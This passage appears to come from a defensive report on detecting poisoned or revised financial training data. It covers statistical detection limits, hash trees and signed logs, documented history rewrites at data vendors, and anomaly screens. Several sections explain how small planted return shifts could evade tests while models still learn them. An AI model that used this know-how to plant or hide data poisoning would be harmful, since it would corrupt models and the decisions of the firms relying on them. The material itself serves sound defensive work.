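*r*\* = *b* − 1/2, if *b* is between 1/2 and 3/4,

*r*\* = (1 − √(1 − *b*))², if *b* is between 3/4 and 1.

As *N* grows, the best test becomes almost error-free when *r* is above *r*\* and no better than guessing when *r* is below it.

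In the example, ln *N* is 14.05 and the altered fraction is 1/10,000, so *b* = 9.21 / 14.05 = 0.656. The boundary is then *r*\* = 0.156, which corresponds to a shift of √(2 × 0.156 × 14.05), or about 2.1 standard deviations. For a stock with 1% volatility, if the attacker changes each of the 126 returns by less than about 2.1 percentage points, no test that looks only at these values can reliably detect the change. With ten altered values instead of 126, the limit rises to about 3.2 standard deviations.

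Identifying which values are false takes a bigger shift. Before a value is examined, the odds that it is false are one in 10,000. If the attacker has shifted the false values by μ standard deviations, a value *x* is e<sup>μ*x* − μ²/2</sup> times as likely to occur among them as among the clean ones. A typical false value has *x* = μ, which makes this ratio e<sup>μ²/2</sup>. The odds become even when this ratio reaches 10,000, which happens when μ is √(2 ln 10,000), or about 4.3. With a smaller shift, a value of *x* = μ is more likely to be clean than false, so no test can reliably pick out the altered values. Finding all 126 without a mistake would take a shift of around eight standard deviations.

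If the shifts are between 2.1 and 4.3 standard deviations, a test may detect that a file contains too many large returns without identifying which ones are false. The checker would have good reason to distrust the file but would need another method to repair it.

Donoho and Jin's higher criticism test develops an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told of a psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, although 12.5 would be expected by chance. Higher criticism makes the same comparison at many thresholds. At each one, it counts the values beyond the threshold, subtracts the count expected by chance, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the count. It reports the largest result.

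The best threshold is often well above the size of the shift. Suppose the attacker has raised the 126 returns by three standard deviations. About 1,700 clean values and 63 altered ones should then lie above three standard deviations, but the clean count varies by about 41 from sample to sample, so an excess of 63 is fairly weak evidence of manipulation. Above 4.5 standard deviations, there should be about four clean values and eight altered ones. A test that raises an alarm when it counts nine or more values above 4.5 standard deviations has a false alarm rate of 3% and a power of 89%.

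Donoho and Jin also find that, in the limit of large samples, looking only at the largest value works as well as higher criticism when changes are very rare, which here means fewer than about 34. With more changes, it does worse than higher criticism, as does a popular method that controls the expected share of false flags. With 126 altered values the difference is slight, since the smallest change detectable from the largest value alone is about 2.2 standard deviations.

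### Why the limit is higher for real returns

The boundary is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the limit as the number of values grows indefinitely. With a million values, the test's performance does not yet change sharply at a shift of 2.1 standard deviations. At that shift, about 17 clean values and two false ones should lie above 4.2 standard deviations, and the clean count alone varies by about four. The test becomes dependable in this dataset only when the shift is close to three standard deviations.

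Donoho and Jin warn that the sample sizes needed near the boundary can be enormous. In one of their calculations, the changes are detectable in theory, but even with ten billion values the expected excess is 2.29, which is below the score of about 2.50 that clean data typically produces on the higher criticism test.

The formula also assumes that the noise is independent, normally distributed and of known size. In the example above, the checker expects about four clean values above 4.5 standard deviations. If the true volatility is 5% higher than the checker's estimate, about 11 clean values will exceed that threshold, nearly as many as the 12 or 13 expected after tampering. Nobody can estimate a stock's volatility on a particular day to within 5%, so this test would often raise false alarms on clean data. The noise isn't independent either, since hundreds of stocks can fall sharply on the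 same day.

Heavy tails raise the limit even if the checker knows their exact shape. For changes scattered at random, the signal available to the best test, measured in standard errors, is

(*m* / √*N*) × √(*I* − 1),

where *m* is the number of altered values. *I* measures how much more likely the altered values are under tampering than under clean noise, averaged over those values. For normal noise *I* is e<sup>μ²</sup>, and setting the signal equal to 1 gives the boundary of 2.1 standard deviations again. For the *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, *I* works out as 1 + 2μ² + (5/8)μ⁴, which grows much more slowly. A signal of 1 now requires a shift of 3.1 standard deviations, and the usual 5% false alarms and 80% power require 5.1. A typical false value is more likely false than clean only when the shift is about ten standard deviations, compared with 4.3 under normal noise.

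Donoho and Jin's own formula for double-exponential noise, which also has heavier tails than the normal distribution, gives 3.1 standard deviations for this dataset too. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a much wider range of noise and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) also treats the normal case as part of a more general theory. A checker can therefore calculate the limit for almost any distribution, but has to know which one applies. For returns, it is uncertain even whether losses or gains have the heavier tail. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* found heavier tails for losses across markets, while LeBaron found some signs of the opposite in individual stocks.

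These limits all assume that the attacker adds something to the true value. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) sets out a more general model, in which clean values follow one distribution and altered values another, and a test depends on the difference between the two. If someone swaps the returns of two dates, there is no difference, because the file contains the same numbers as before. A test that ignores dates therefore cannot detect the swap, however large the two returns are. A test that uses dates might detect it, for instance because a 6% fall now appears in a week when no other stock moved.

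### False signals the size of real ones

The real signals behind return forecasts are about as small as a shift of one basis point a day. The usual measure of a forecast is *R*², the share of variation in returns it explains on data the model did not see in training. Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), a standard reference on forecasting individual US stocks' returns, reported a monthly *R*² of about 0.4% for its best neural network.

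Newer estimates are no higher. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) test nine forecasting methods in the same setting on data from 1987 to 2021 and find a monthly *R*² of 0.07% to 0.33%. For comparison with the earlier example, a stock with 1% daily volatility has a monthly volatility of about 4.6%. At the highest *R*², the predictable part of its return has a standard deviation of √0.0033 times that, or about 0.26% a month, which is a little over one basis point per trading day.

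Signals this weak can be very valuable when a fund applies them to thousands of stocks. Barendse and Cheng's best method has an *R*² of only 0.33%, but a portfolio that buys the stocks with the highest forecasts and bets against those with the lowest has a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, compared with about 0.6 for the S&P 500 over the same period. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility.

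In daily data, a signal can have no visible effect on *R*². Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested many models on daily returns. Among their strongest benchmarks was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. Its *R*² for US stocks was between −0.25% and −0.03%, slightly worse than always forecasting zero, and it predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time. Yet a portfolio based on its rankings earned 42% to 47% a year before trading costs. Because the portfolio trades every day, costs would consume much or all of that return, but the rankings clearly contained information. Like average accuracy, *R*² may therefore barely change after a harmful manipulation.

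A false signal that is too weak for a test to detect in a single stock is generally also too weak for a model to learn from that stock, because the model faces the same noise as the checker. But return models usually learn from all stocks together, so they can learn weaker signals. Suppose someone adds one basis point to the next day's return whenever a certain feature is in its top tenth. This affects 126,000 of the 1.26 million values, and the average shift is 3.5 standard errors from zero if the returns are independent. A checker who knew which feature to test would notice it. A checker who had to test 1,000 features, and wanted only a 5% chance of any false alarm, would need a shift of 3.9 standard errors and would miss this one more often than not.

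Not all models would learn such a pattern. Shen and Xiu's *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?* shows that ridge regression, which shrinks the influence of every feature but drops none, can use very weak signals. Lasso, which drops most features, does no better than a forecast of zero in the same conditions. So the methods best at finding weak signals are probably also the most likely to learn false ones.

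Detecting the pattern might not help. Researchers at a fund search for features that predict returns by about a basis point a day, and the false pattern has this form. A significant result would look like a discovery, and they might well build the pattern into the model, because they can't use statistics alone to distinguish a real market pattern from one an insider planted.

True predictability may be much higher than these figures suggest. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, point out that a model with many parameters and limited data makes large estimation errors, so its *R*² understates how predictable returns really are. They derive a lower bound for the true figure,

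(*R*² + *L*) / (1 + *L*),

where *L* measures how much noise the model absorbs from its training data. For the US market as a whole, the bound comes to at least 20%, while the best existing models achieve 1% to 2% a month.

This estimate is uncertain because the proof assumes that the noise has the same distribution in every period, which conflicts with clustered volatility. It also assumes a finite fourth moment (the average of the noise's fourth power), which conflicts with tails that have an exponent near 3. Even if the bound is right, it doesn't make a checker's work easier. Predictability that no available model can find can't help a checker tell a false signal from a real one, and the signals that models do find are still tiny.

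### What makes smaller changes detectable

Changes that follow a simple pattern are much easier to detect than scattered ones. Suppose the 126 altered returns belong to one stock and lie on consecutive days. The checker can average the returns in every 126-day stretch of every stock, which is about 1.2 million overlapping stretches. Even with an alarm line strict enough for so many tests, the checker can detect a shift of about 0.55 standard deviations under normal noise, compared with two to three for scattered changes. The stretch that triggers the alarm also shows where to look. This is still a large manipulation, because at 1% volatility it adds about 70% to the stock's return in half a year.

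Knowing beforehand where to look lowers the limit further. If access logs showed that a suspect had edited 126 particular values, a single test of their average could detect a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The logs help, even if they prove nothing about the edits, because the checker no longer has to allow for a million other places where chance could produce an odd result.

A related series can remove much of the noise. Some companies have two classes of shares that trade separately but rise and fall almost together. If the difference between their daily returns has a standard deviation of 0.1% instead of 1%, the number of days needed to detect a given shift falls by a factor of 100. Detecting a shift of one basis point a day then takes about 620 days instead of 61,800. This works only if the attacker altered one series and not the other.

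Outside information can sometimes reveal a manipulation without a statistical test. An extra basis point a day compounds to about 29% over ten years, so a price history built from the altered returns can't match the true price at both the beginning and the end of the decade. Anyone who knows those two prices can find the discrepancy, while a test on the returns would need centuries of data to detect it. An attacker could avoid this by subtracting on some days what they added on others.

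Comparing the data with a trusted second copy removes the noise entirely, so none of these limits apply.

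## Checking where data came from and whether its history was altered

A second copy is useful only if someone saved it before the manipulation and can show that nobody has changed it since. A firm therefore has to start keeping copies before it suspects anything. For each delivery of data, the work has six steps:

1. Save the files exactly as they arrived, with the date and time, in storage that the people who prepare training data can read but not change. This is the snapshot.
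2. Compute a hash, which is a short fingerprint, of each file or partition (one stock's prices for one month, say) and store the hashes somewhere else.
3. Verify the supplier's digital signature, if there is one.
4. Record every transformation between the snapshot and the training table, including the code, the settings, any lookup tables and who ran it.
5. Compare the new delivery with the previous one over the dates that both cover.
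6. Find the cause of each difference, and keep unexplained changes out of training.

A data engineer has to save a snapshot of the files before cleaning them. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a wrong value came from the vendor or from the cleaning.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one digit of the file gives a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a file's hash matches the one stored last year, the file is the same as it was then.

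A mismatch is harder to interpret, because saving 100.50 as 100.5 or sorting the rows differently changes the hash even though every price is the same. It's best to hash the files exactly as received and compare the values separately. The firm also has to keep the old file, because it can't recover the old values from the file's hash.

Anyone who can change a file can usually recompute its hash as well, so a hash stored next to the file gives little protection. A digital signature solves this problem. The supplier computes the signature from the file's hash using a secret number called a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. The client should get the public key by a separate route, since an attacker who could replace both the data and the public key could sign altered data with their own private key,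 and the signature would pass the check.

The main official guidance on these methods is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends using signature standards that can resist quantum computers and having each person who revises a dataset sign the revision. It also recommends signing a dataset when it is ingested, which a firm can do itself if the supplier doesn't sign. The firm's signature protects the data from then on, but doesn't show whether it was altered earlier.

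### Finding one altered price

A hash tree can show where ten years of prices were changed, while a single hash of them all can show only that something changed. To build the tree, the firm hashes each price, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, is left.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It hashes a price by dividing the price in cents by 97 and keeping the remainder. It hashes a pair of numbers by multiplying the left one by ten, adding the right one, dividing by 97 and again keeping the remainder. Suppose a stock closes on eight days at $100.12, $100.47, $100.31, $100.68, $100.55, $100.90, $101.02 and $100.80, and someone then raises the fourth price by one cent, or about one basis point.

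| Part of the tree | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–8 (root) | 92 | 5 |
| Days 1–4 | 33 | 34 |
| Days 5–8 | 53 | 53 |
| Days 1–2 | 72 | 72 |
| Days 3–4 | 89 | 90 |
| Day 3 | 40 | 40 |
| Day 4 | 77 | 78 |

The roots differ, so the checker compares the two halves and finds that the change is in days 1–4. Within that half, only the hash for days 3–4 differs, and within that pair, only day 4. Finding the changed price takes three steps below the root, and it would take 21 for the 1.26 million returns in the earlier example. A vendor and a client can locate a discrepancy by exchanging a few dozen hashes instead of the whole dataset. They have to exchange more when many values have changed, because the checker has to follow more branches.

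The toy function isn't secure, because raising a price by 97 cents leaves its hash and every hash above it unchanged. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind. In practice, the lowest level of the tree would usually hold partitions instead of single prices, because a checker who has both copies of a partition can subtract one from the other to find the changed prices.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

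The record of hashes and transformations needs protection as well. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to recompute all the later ones. An administrator with full control of the log could do that, so the firm can send the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, at the end of each day. Comparing the log with the auditor's hash would then reveal changes to entries from previous days, but the administrator could still alter the current day's entries undetected.

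For each transformation, the log should contain hashes of the input, the code, the settings and the output. A checker can then rerun the step and see whether it produces the same result.

The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only database. When someone updates a value, the firm stores the update as a new entry and keeps the old one. The firm checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database.

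Such a log is particularly useful for fraud labels, which legitimately change for weeks or months. If every relabelling is a separate entry with a date, a name and a reason, the bank can reconstruct the labels as they stood on any past day. It can also count how many fraud labels each investigator has reversed.

### Why the market noise disappears

Suppose the true return on some day is *r* and someone has added *e* to it. A test that has only the altered file must detect *e* against the ordinary variation in *r*, which is why the earlier example needed 61,800 trading days to detect a shift of one basis point. A checker with a snapshot can subtract:

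(*r* + *e*) − *r* = *e*.

Subtracting the original returns from the ones being checked cancels out the stock's volatility, heavy tails and turbulent periods. Every unaltered return gives a difference of exactly zero, so a checker can detect a one-basis-point change to a single day's return among 1.26 million.

The smallest visible change depends on rounding. A file that stores prices to the cent can record a change of one basis point in a $100 stock, but the smallest change it can record in a $5 stock is 20 basis points.

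Share splits and dividends complicate the subtraction. If a company has split each share in two between deliveries, the ratio of new to old prices is 0.5 for every date before the split, except where someone has also raised a price by one basis point, which makes it 0.50005. Rounding the halved prices to the nearest cent can produce deviations of about the same size, so it is better to store the unadjusted prices and the adjustment factors separately and compare each with its own earlier version.

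Once noise is removed, the checker's main problem is explaining legitimate revisions. A good explanation should reproduce the new numbers. If a vendor attributes 2,500 changed prices to a dividend, the checker can adjust the old snapshot for that dividend and compare it with the new one again, and any remaining difference has another cause.

Finance researchers have made comparisons like this for three widely used datasets. Large parts of the recorded history had changed in all three, though none is a proven case of poisoning. For two of them, years passed before anyone outside published how much had changed.

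### Analyst recommendations

I/B/E/S is a database of stock analysts' recommendations, which researchers and funds use to test trading strategies. In *Rewriting History*, Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009) compared seven downloads of its full history, made between 2000 and 2007. They matched records by broker, company and date, and ignored recommendations dated after the earlier download's last date so that new records wouldn't count as changes. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed from one download to the next. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some analysts' names were missing.

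The 2008 working paper by Ljungqvist and colleagues also compares the earlier downloads with a corrected version of the 2007 data. Between 16.1% and 34.6% of trading signals, such as upgrades and downgrades, differed in the corrected version. Changing one recommendation usually changes the next signal too, because upgrades and downgrades are defined relative to the previous recommendation.

These differences lowered some backtested returns and raised others. In the 2004 download, stocks gained an average of 2.30% over the three days around an upgrade, compared with 3.02% in the corrected data. A fund using the 2004 download would have underestimated the value of upgrades. But from January 2001 to July 2002, a strategy based on changes in analysts' average recommendation looked 17% more profitable in the 2002 download than in the corrected data.

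The vendor, Thomson Financial, attributed most of the added and deleted records to a handling error. Thomson used a lookup table to translate each broker's wording into a five-point scale. When a broker changed "market perform" to "mkt. performer", a clerk sometimes overwrote the old entry instead of adding a new one. Thomson's next build of the historical database then omitted every recommendation with the old wording. This removed 1,716 recommendations from one broker in September 2001, and Thomson restored them only in November 2002. Thomson didn't find the cause until the researchers enquired in 2007, although the error had affected the database throughout its existence.

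Most of the altered recommendations had a different cause. Brokers that adopted a new rating scale sometimes asked Thomson to convert their old recommendations to it. Thomson estimated that about 20% of the alterations between 2002 and 2004 were mistakes it made while carrying out these requests.

Thomson's explanation is plausible, and clients with old snapshots could test it, because overwriting an entry should remove all of one broker's recommendations with the same wording. A log also has to cover lookup tables. In Thomson's account, a clerk removed 1,716 records by editing one row of such a table, without editing the records themselves, and a malicious insider could do the same.

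The changes were far from random. Star analysts wrote 11.5% of the recommendations in the 2004 download but only 0.4% of those that changed before the next one, probably because Thomson had mistakenly included the output of eight quantitative research groups and then removed it. Clerical errors can be as concentrated as deliberate edits, so a pattern in the changes is a reason to look for a cause but doesn't prove manipulation.

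### The value factor

The value factor is the return on cheap stocks (those with a low market price relative to their accounting value) minus the return on expensive ones. Kenneth French, a finance professor, publishes it with two related factors, and researchers and investors use all three to judge whether a fund manager has beaten the market. Akey, Robertson and Simutin (2026) compared archived versions of these returns in *Noisy Factors?*. Between the 2005 and 2006 versions, 98% of the value factor's monthly returns changed, by an average of more than two percentage points at an annual rate.

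Either corrections to the raw data or changes in the method could have altered the published returns. To separate the two, Akey and colleagues wrote their own program from a published description of the method. They ran the same program on share prices and company accounts as archived in 2010 and as archived in 2022, so any difference between the two results had to come from the raw data. They then compared these differences with the changes in French's published returns between the same two years.

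For months before 1964, the correlations for the three factors were between 0.65 and 0.70. Squaring them shows that the raw data could explain 42% to 49% of the variation in French's changes. From 1964 onwards, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.12, so the raw data explained less than 2%. Akey and colleagues conclude that changes in method caused most of the later revisions.

This is good evidence about the period from 2010 to 2022, but it can't explain the large change between 2005 and 2006, because the researchers could not get a complete set of raw data from before 2010. The test also can't distinguish changes in method from any corrections to the homemade table that French used until 2022 to link share prices to company accounts.

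When Akey and colleagues switched from the 2010 version of French's factors to the 2022 version, more than half of their yearly estimates of mutual funds' risk-adjusted performance changed by over one percentage point. With their fixed program, fewer than 0.25% changed that much.

They also point to a possible conflict of interest. Dimensional Fund Advisors, an investment company known for value investing, has produced the factors since 2003, but nobody disclosed this until 2023. For the period since 1993, the revisions made the value factor look more profitable relative to its risk, while the fixed program showed a slight decline. A commercial interest isn't evidence of manipulation. Fama and French's *Production of U.S. Rm-Rf, SMB, and HML in the Fama-French Data Library* (2023) describes the data corrections and rule changes, and Akey and colleagues trace the largest improvements to two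 changes in how the factors treat accounting rules from the early 1990s. The choice and timing of such changes were still discretionary, so a provenance record should include who produces a dataset and what else they sell.

French's website now makes this kind of check easier. For a related set of five factors, the Tuck School of Business' *Historical Data* page has a dated version for each year and points to a list of changes in the underlying price data.

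A firm can apply the same method more precisely to its own training data because it has all the code. It can see the effect of changes in the data by running the old code on the old and new snapshots, and the effect of changes in the code by running the old and new code on the same snapshot.

### ESG scores

ESG scores rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared two downloads of scores from the vendor Refinitiv, one from September 2018 and one from September 2020. Both covered 2011 to 2017, but the median score was 18% lower in the later download, and the median environmental score was 44% lower.

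Refinitiv had changed its scoring method in April 2020 and applied the new one to past years. For example, it gave different weights to different industries and scored unanswered yes-or-no questions as zero instead of 0.5. In the old data, Berg and colleagues found no relationship between the average of a company's environmental and social scores and its later share returns. In the new data, companies whose average was one standard deviation higher had annual returns 0.94 percentage points higher. Investors could not have used the new scores to earn that extra return, because the scores didn't exist at the time.

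A model trained on the revised history would learn this relationship as if it had been available to investors. Berg and colleagues argue that Refinitiv had an incentive to create it, because investors prefer scores that predict returns. They also found that companies with higher returns in a given year tended to get better revised environmental and social scores for that year. This fits their argument, but it doesn't show that anyone at Refinitiv chose the method for that reason.

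The scores continued to change after the new method was in place. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the historical scores changed, although only 6% of companies had any change in the raw data that the researchers could download. Most of the score changes were small, and part of the gap may be innocent, because the scores are percentile ranks and correcting one company's data can change the scores of others in its industry. But Refinitiv had told clients in 2020 that it would stop changing scores more than about three years old, and a client comparing two snapshots could see that scores as far back as 2011 were still changing.

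Refinitiv rejected the criticism. According to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*, a spokesperson said the company had consulted clients from 2019, announced the new method in a press release, and kept clients informed. The spokesperson called the conclusion that Refinitiv had made changes secretly "patently false". This fairly answers the criticism of the 2020 change, which Berg and colleagues agree was public. But their complaint about unannounced changes also covers the six weeks in 2021, which the spokesperson doesn't mention in the quoted reply.

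### Comparing vendors

Comparing the data with a second vendor's can sometimes reveal an alteration made before the data reached the firm. The two vendors' numbers may differ slightly for legitimate reasons, such as one using the price from the exchange's closing auction and the other the last ordinary trade. If the difference between their daily returns for a stock has a standard deviation of 0.02%, then by the earlier formula, detecting a constant shift of one basis point in one vendor's returns takes about 25 trading days. This is much slower than using a snapshot, but far faster than testing one vendor's returns alone. The checker would still need the exchange's own records to find out which vendor is wrong.

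The comparison fails if both vendors have the same source. Vendors often buy the same exchange feed or resell each other's data, so a value that is false at the source will be false in all of their copies. A firm should therefore ask each vendor where every important field comes from. Vendors may also edit one database to match another. In 2003, Thomson's attempt to reconcile I/B/E/S with First Call, another of its databases, removed many analysts' names from old recommendations.

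Comparing vendors is also a weak check when they are expected to disagree, as with ratings. Berg and colleagues found that the correlations between Refinitiv's scores and those of MSCI and Sustainalytics changed little across the downloads, even though Refinitiv's median score fell sharply. Correlation does not reveal a change that lowers all of a vendor's scores together.

### Official guidance since 2025

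The NSA document is the most detailed official guide on protecting training data, but its advice about changed data is brief. It tells dataset publishers to confirm that the new content is clean, or else remove it or flag it for review. That isn't enough for a price history in which thousands of values legitimately change after a dividend.

It also suggests that gradual changes in a model's inputs or performance are more likely to come from drift (natural change in the process that generates the data) and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a poor rule for financial data. A market crash is abrupt, and the gradual attacks on credit and fraud models described earlier are designed to look like drift. Comparing snapshots avoids the problem, because it reveals an edit to a past record however slowly the attacker works.

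In March 2026, agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, released a broader guide to AI supply chains, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. It doesn't replace the 2025 document, and it refers readers there for ordinary data security. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), which summarizes the changes from an earlier edition, lists a new section on quarantine. The advice is to keep external data on an isolated system, scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning, and only then move it to internal systems. Quarantine would be a natural time for a fund to compare a new delivery with the last snapshot.

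NIST is preparing more formal security controls, and its January draft outline for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) proposes controls for provenance, data integrity and changes to system configuration, among many others. The two worked examples will be equipment maintenance and recruitment, so financial firms will have to adapt them. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. When it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, the January outline was still the latest version available.

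### What these checks can miss

A valid signature shows who sent the data and that it hasn't changed since the sender signed it, but the data may still be false. App Annie could have signed its hand-edited estimates, and banks could have signed the false figures they submitted for LIBOR, formerly a leading benchmark for interest rates. The NCSC-NZ guide also warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes made before publication.

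Comparisons also can't reveal a manipulation older than the first snapshot. A firm can look for earlier copies in its own backups, in university libraries or with the vendor's other clients. Akey and colleagues found some old factor returns in the Internet Archive, which stores past versions of web pages. Some vendors sell point-in-time data, which shows what was known on each past date. Refinitiv began offering it for ESG scores in January 2021. But point-in-time data is the vendor's own account of its history, so a copy a client saved at the time is better evidence.

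False changes can also be hard to find among legitimate ones. There were 57,784 differences between the 2003 and 2004 downloads of I/B/E/S. If someone had added 100 malicious changes, an investigator who checked 200 differences at random would have had only a 29% chance of finding at least one. Explaining the legitimate changes in bulk makes the search much easier. If known causes accounted for 99% of the legitimate changes and none of the malicious ones, 678 differences would remain, and a random 200 of those would include about 30 malicious changes. But an attacker who knows that a broker is about to restate its ratings could make false changes that look like part of the restatement.

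Some data has no outside provider to sign it. Features that a firm computes itself are easier to check than other data of this kind, because the firm can sign its own output and rerun the recorded code on the original inputs. Rounding differences between computers can change the hash, so the checker may have to compare the results within a tiny tolerance.

Text collected from the web is much harder to verify. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users download. According to the NSA guidance, gaining enough control to poison some of these datasets costs $60 to $1,000. If the publisher included a hash of each original page, users can detect the change and discard the page. A fund that collects news and company pages with its own program has no original hash to compare with. It can prove what a page contained on the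 day it was collected, but not that the content was genuine.

The NSA guidance suggests trusting an item from the web only when many sites carry it, because an attacker would then have to alter many of them. This check works less well for financial news, since dozens of sites may reprint the same agency story or press release.

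## Screening prices, transactions and filings for anomalies

A firm without a trusted copy of its data has to check the values themselves for anomalies. Firms that have a copy should do this too, because comparing the data with it can't reveal values that were already false when they arrived. The available screens range from simple rules to neural networks.

The examples below apply several of them to ten days of invented prices for one stock. The stock closed at $100.00 the day before the ten days began, and its daily volatility is 1%.

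| Day | Low | High | True close | True return | Close with daily drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.60 | 101.20 | 100.80 | 0.80% | 100.90 |
| 2 | 98.90 | 100.90 | 99.50 | −1.29% | 99.70 |
| 3 | 99.00 | 100.70 | 100.10 | 0.60% | 100.40 |
| 4 | 99.90 | 102.10 | 101.50 | 1.40% | 101.91 |
| 5 | 100.20 | 101.95 | 100.90 | −0.59% | 101.41 |
| 6 | 100.30 | 101.90 | 101.20 | 0.30% | 101.81 |
| 7 | 99.50 | 101.30 | 99.90 | −1.28% | 100.60 |
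| 8 | 99.40 | 100.90 | 100.40 | 0.50% | 101.21 |
| 9 | 99.20 | 100.70 | 99.60 | −0.80% | 100.50 |
| 10 | 99.40 | 101.30 | 100.90 | 1.31% | 101.91 |

The last column shows a drift of 0.1 percentage points added to every daily return. The other two alterations affect only the close on day 5. A misplaced decimal turns $100.90 into $10.09, and a one-off change of one standard deviation raises it to $101.91. Changing one close alters two returns in opposite directions. After the one-off change, the return on day 5 is 0.40% instead of −0.59%, and the return on day 6 is −0.70% instead of 0.30%. Both false returns are well within the stock's normal range.

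### Rules that correct data must satisfy

By definition, a day's low can't be above its high, and the close can't be outside that range. The misplaced decimal breaks this rule because $10.09 is far below the day's low of $100.20. The one-off change passes because $101.91 is just under the high. The drift breaks the rule on days 8 and 10, when the false closes are above the day's high. The drift would also pass if someone had raised the highs and lows by the same percentage, as a false dividend adjustment would.

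A trade's price should normally fall between the bid (the highest price a buyer offers) and the ask (the lowest a seller accepts). This rule needs some tolerance because some trades are recorded late, and the checker then compares them with the wrong quotes.

Option prices provide a stricter test. A call option gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put gives the right to sell it. For European-style options on a share that pays no dividend before they expire,

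call − put = share price − present value of the fixed price.

If put-call parity fails by more than trading costs, traders can make a riskless profit, so large gaps don't last. Suppose that on day 5 a three-month call with a strike price of $100 costs $4.23, the matching put costs $2.33, and $100 in three months is worth $99.00 today. The share price should then be $4.23 − $2.33 + $99.00 = $100.90. With a tolerance of 20 cents, this test catches the one-off change, where the gap is $1.01, and catches the drift on day 3. The test needs option and share prices from the same moment, and it can't be used on the many shares that have no actively traded options.

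In company filings, assets must equal liabilities plus equity. Someone who adds $10 million to a company's cash breaks this identity, but adding $10 million to equity as well restores it. The cash flow statement would then no longer match the change in cash, so the attacker would have to edit that too. Each additional identity checked requires another edit. The checks should allow for rounding and for how a vendor arranges its fields. If a vendor stores outside shareholders' stakes in subsidiaries separately from equity, thousands of its balance sheets may appear not to balance.

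An account's opening balance, plus payments in and minus payments out, must equal its closing balance. Checking this catches an invented or deleted payment unless someone also changed the balances.

Such rules rarely raise false alarms, so a checker can realistically investigate every violation. However, a violation doesn't show which field is wrong, and the rules miss any false value that satisfies all of them, however harmful it is.

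### Median filters and changing volatility

An outlier filter compares a price with its neighbours. The obvious version measures how many standard deviations the price is from their average, but a large error distorts both the average and the standard deviation. The closes for days 3 to 7, including the one with the misplaced decimal, have an average of $82.56 and a standard deviation of $40.52, so the false price is only 1.79 standard deviations from the average. No value in a set of five can be further away than that, so a filter set at three standard deviations would miss a price that is wrong by a factor of ten.

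Medians avoid this problem. The checker takes the median of the five closes, then measures spread as the median distance of the closes from that value. Multiplying the spread by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data is normally distributed. For the misplaced decimal, the median is $100.10 and the scaled spread is $1.63, so the false price is 55 scaled spreads from the median. The one-off change is 0.7 scaled spreads away, so it passes. The drift also passes, because it raises the neighbouring prices almost as much as the price under test.

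The main settings are the number of neighbours and the alarm threshold, which is often between three and ten units. A very short stretch of prices can have almost no spread, which makes an ordinary move look extreme, so many filters also set a minimum spread.

A volatility model adjusts the threshold for flagging a return to market conditions. One common version updates its variance estimate daily, taking 94% of the previous estimate and 6% of the latest squared return. The checker divides each return by the estimated volatility and flags large results, such as those above 4 in absolute value. On day 5 the estimated volatility is 1.02%, so the misplaced decimal scores −88 and the one-off change scores 0.4. With the drift, no day scores above 1.5.

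An error left in the data can hide others. The misplaced decimal causes a return of −90% on day 5 and +903% on day 6. If the checker updates the model with those returns, the model's volatility estimate for day 7 is 222%. The estimate takes about 150 trading days to fall far enough for a 10% price drop to score above four again. The checker should therefore correct confirmed errors before updating the model.

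### Adding up small shifts

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for shifts that are too small to notice on any one day. Let *z* be the day's return minus its expected value, divided by the volatility. The checker keeps a running total,

*S*<sub>today</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>yesterday</sub> + *z* − *k*),

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a line *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the checker wants to detect. Without a shift, the total keeps falling back towards zero, but a persistent shift larger than *k* makes it climb. A second total with the signs reversed looks for downward shifts.

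The drift in the example is a tenth of a standard deviation a day, so *k* is 0.05. With normal noise and an expected return of zero, an alarm line of 27 gives one false alarm about every ten years. In the ten days of the example, the total never exceeds 2.1, compared with 1.9 for the true prices. On average, the alarm comes after about 375 trading days, by which time the drift has raised the price by 45%. This delay is consistent with the earlier calculations of how much data a test needs. CUSUM doesn't reduce that amount, but it lets the checker test for a drift without guessing when it began.

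It also can't detect an alteration that cancels itself out. The one-off change raises one return and lowers the next, so the total is almost unchanged by day 7.

### Comparing related series

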